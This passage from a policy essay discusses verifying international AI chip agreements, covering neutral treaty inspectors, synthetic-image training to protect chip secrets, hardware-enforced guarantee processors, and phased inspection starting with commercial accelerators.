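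Multilateral treaties offer good precedent for neutral inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for bilateral treaties, in which the two states usually inspected each other. They argue that states would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

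A neutral authority would also attract spies, because it might hold secrets from every major chip company. Splitting keys and limiting the software's output would therefore still be worthwhile. Companies would probably insist on these measures anyway. Semiconductor Engineering's *Secure Data Sharing Becoming Critical For Chip Manufacturing* reports that they want assurances against leaks before sharing data to solve manufacturing problems, even though sharing would help them.

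Researchers already face legal limits on sharing chip images, so Gehrmann and colleagues released only the trained SAMSEM model. But a trained model can leak information about its training images. Lee and colleagues propose training the shared software only on artificial images. They used 505 small images of a smart-card chip to train one program that generates new layouts and another that makes those layouts look like microscope images. The owner keeps the real images and both programs, and shares only the software trained on the artificial images.

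Software trained on 5,000 artificial images traced structures on real images more accurately than software trained on 350 real ones. The artificial and real images also formed separate groups in a statistical comparison, which is some evidence that the program that generated the artificial images had not simply copied the originals. The claim that none of the secret wiring survives rests mainly on how that program generates layouts. Because the method is meant to preserve realistic textures, it probably protects the designer's circuit better than it protects the foundry's process.

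Another option is to reduce how many secrets inspectors need to see. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that special processors enforce an agreement's rules, and that an international body or several member states test these processors after manufacture, with full imaging of a random sample. If the members shared the processors' design from the start, inspectors could examine every layer without exposing a company's accelerator. They would still have to confirm that the accelerator could not bypass the processor.

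Owners may be more willing to accept these arrangements after seeing them work on less sensitive chips. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Chip inspectors could begin with accelerators that anyone can buy, and ask for unreleased chips or wafers only after the laboratory had shown it could keep secrets.
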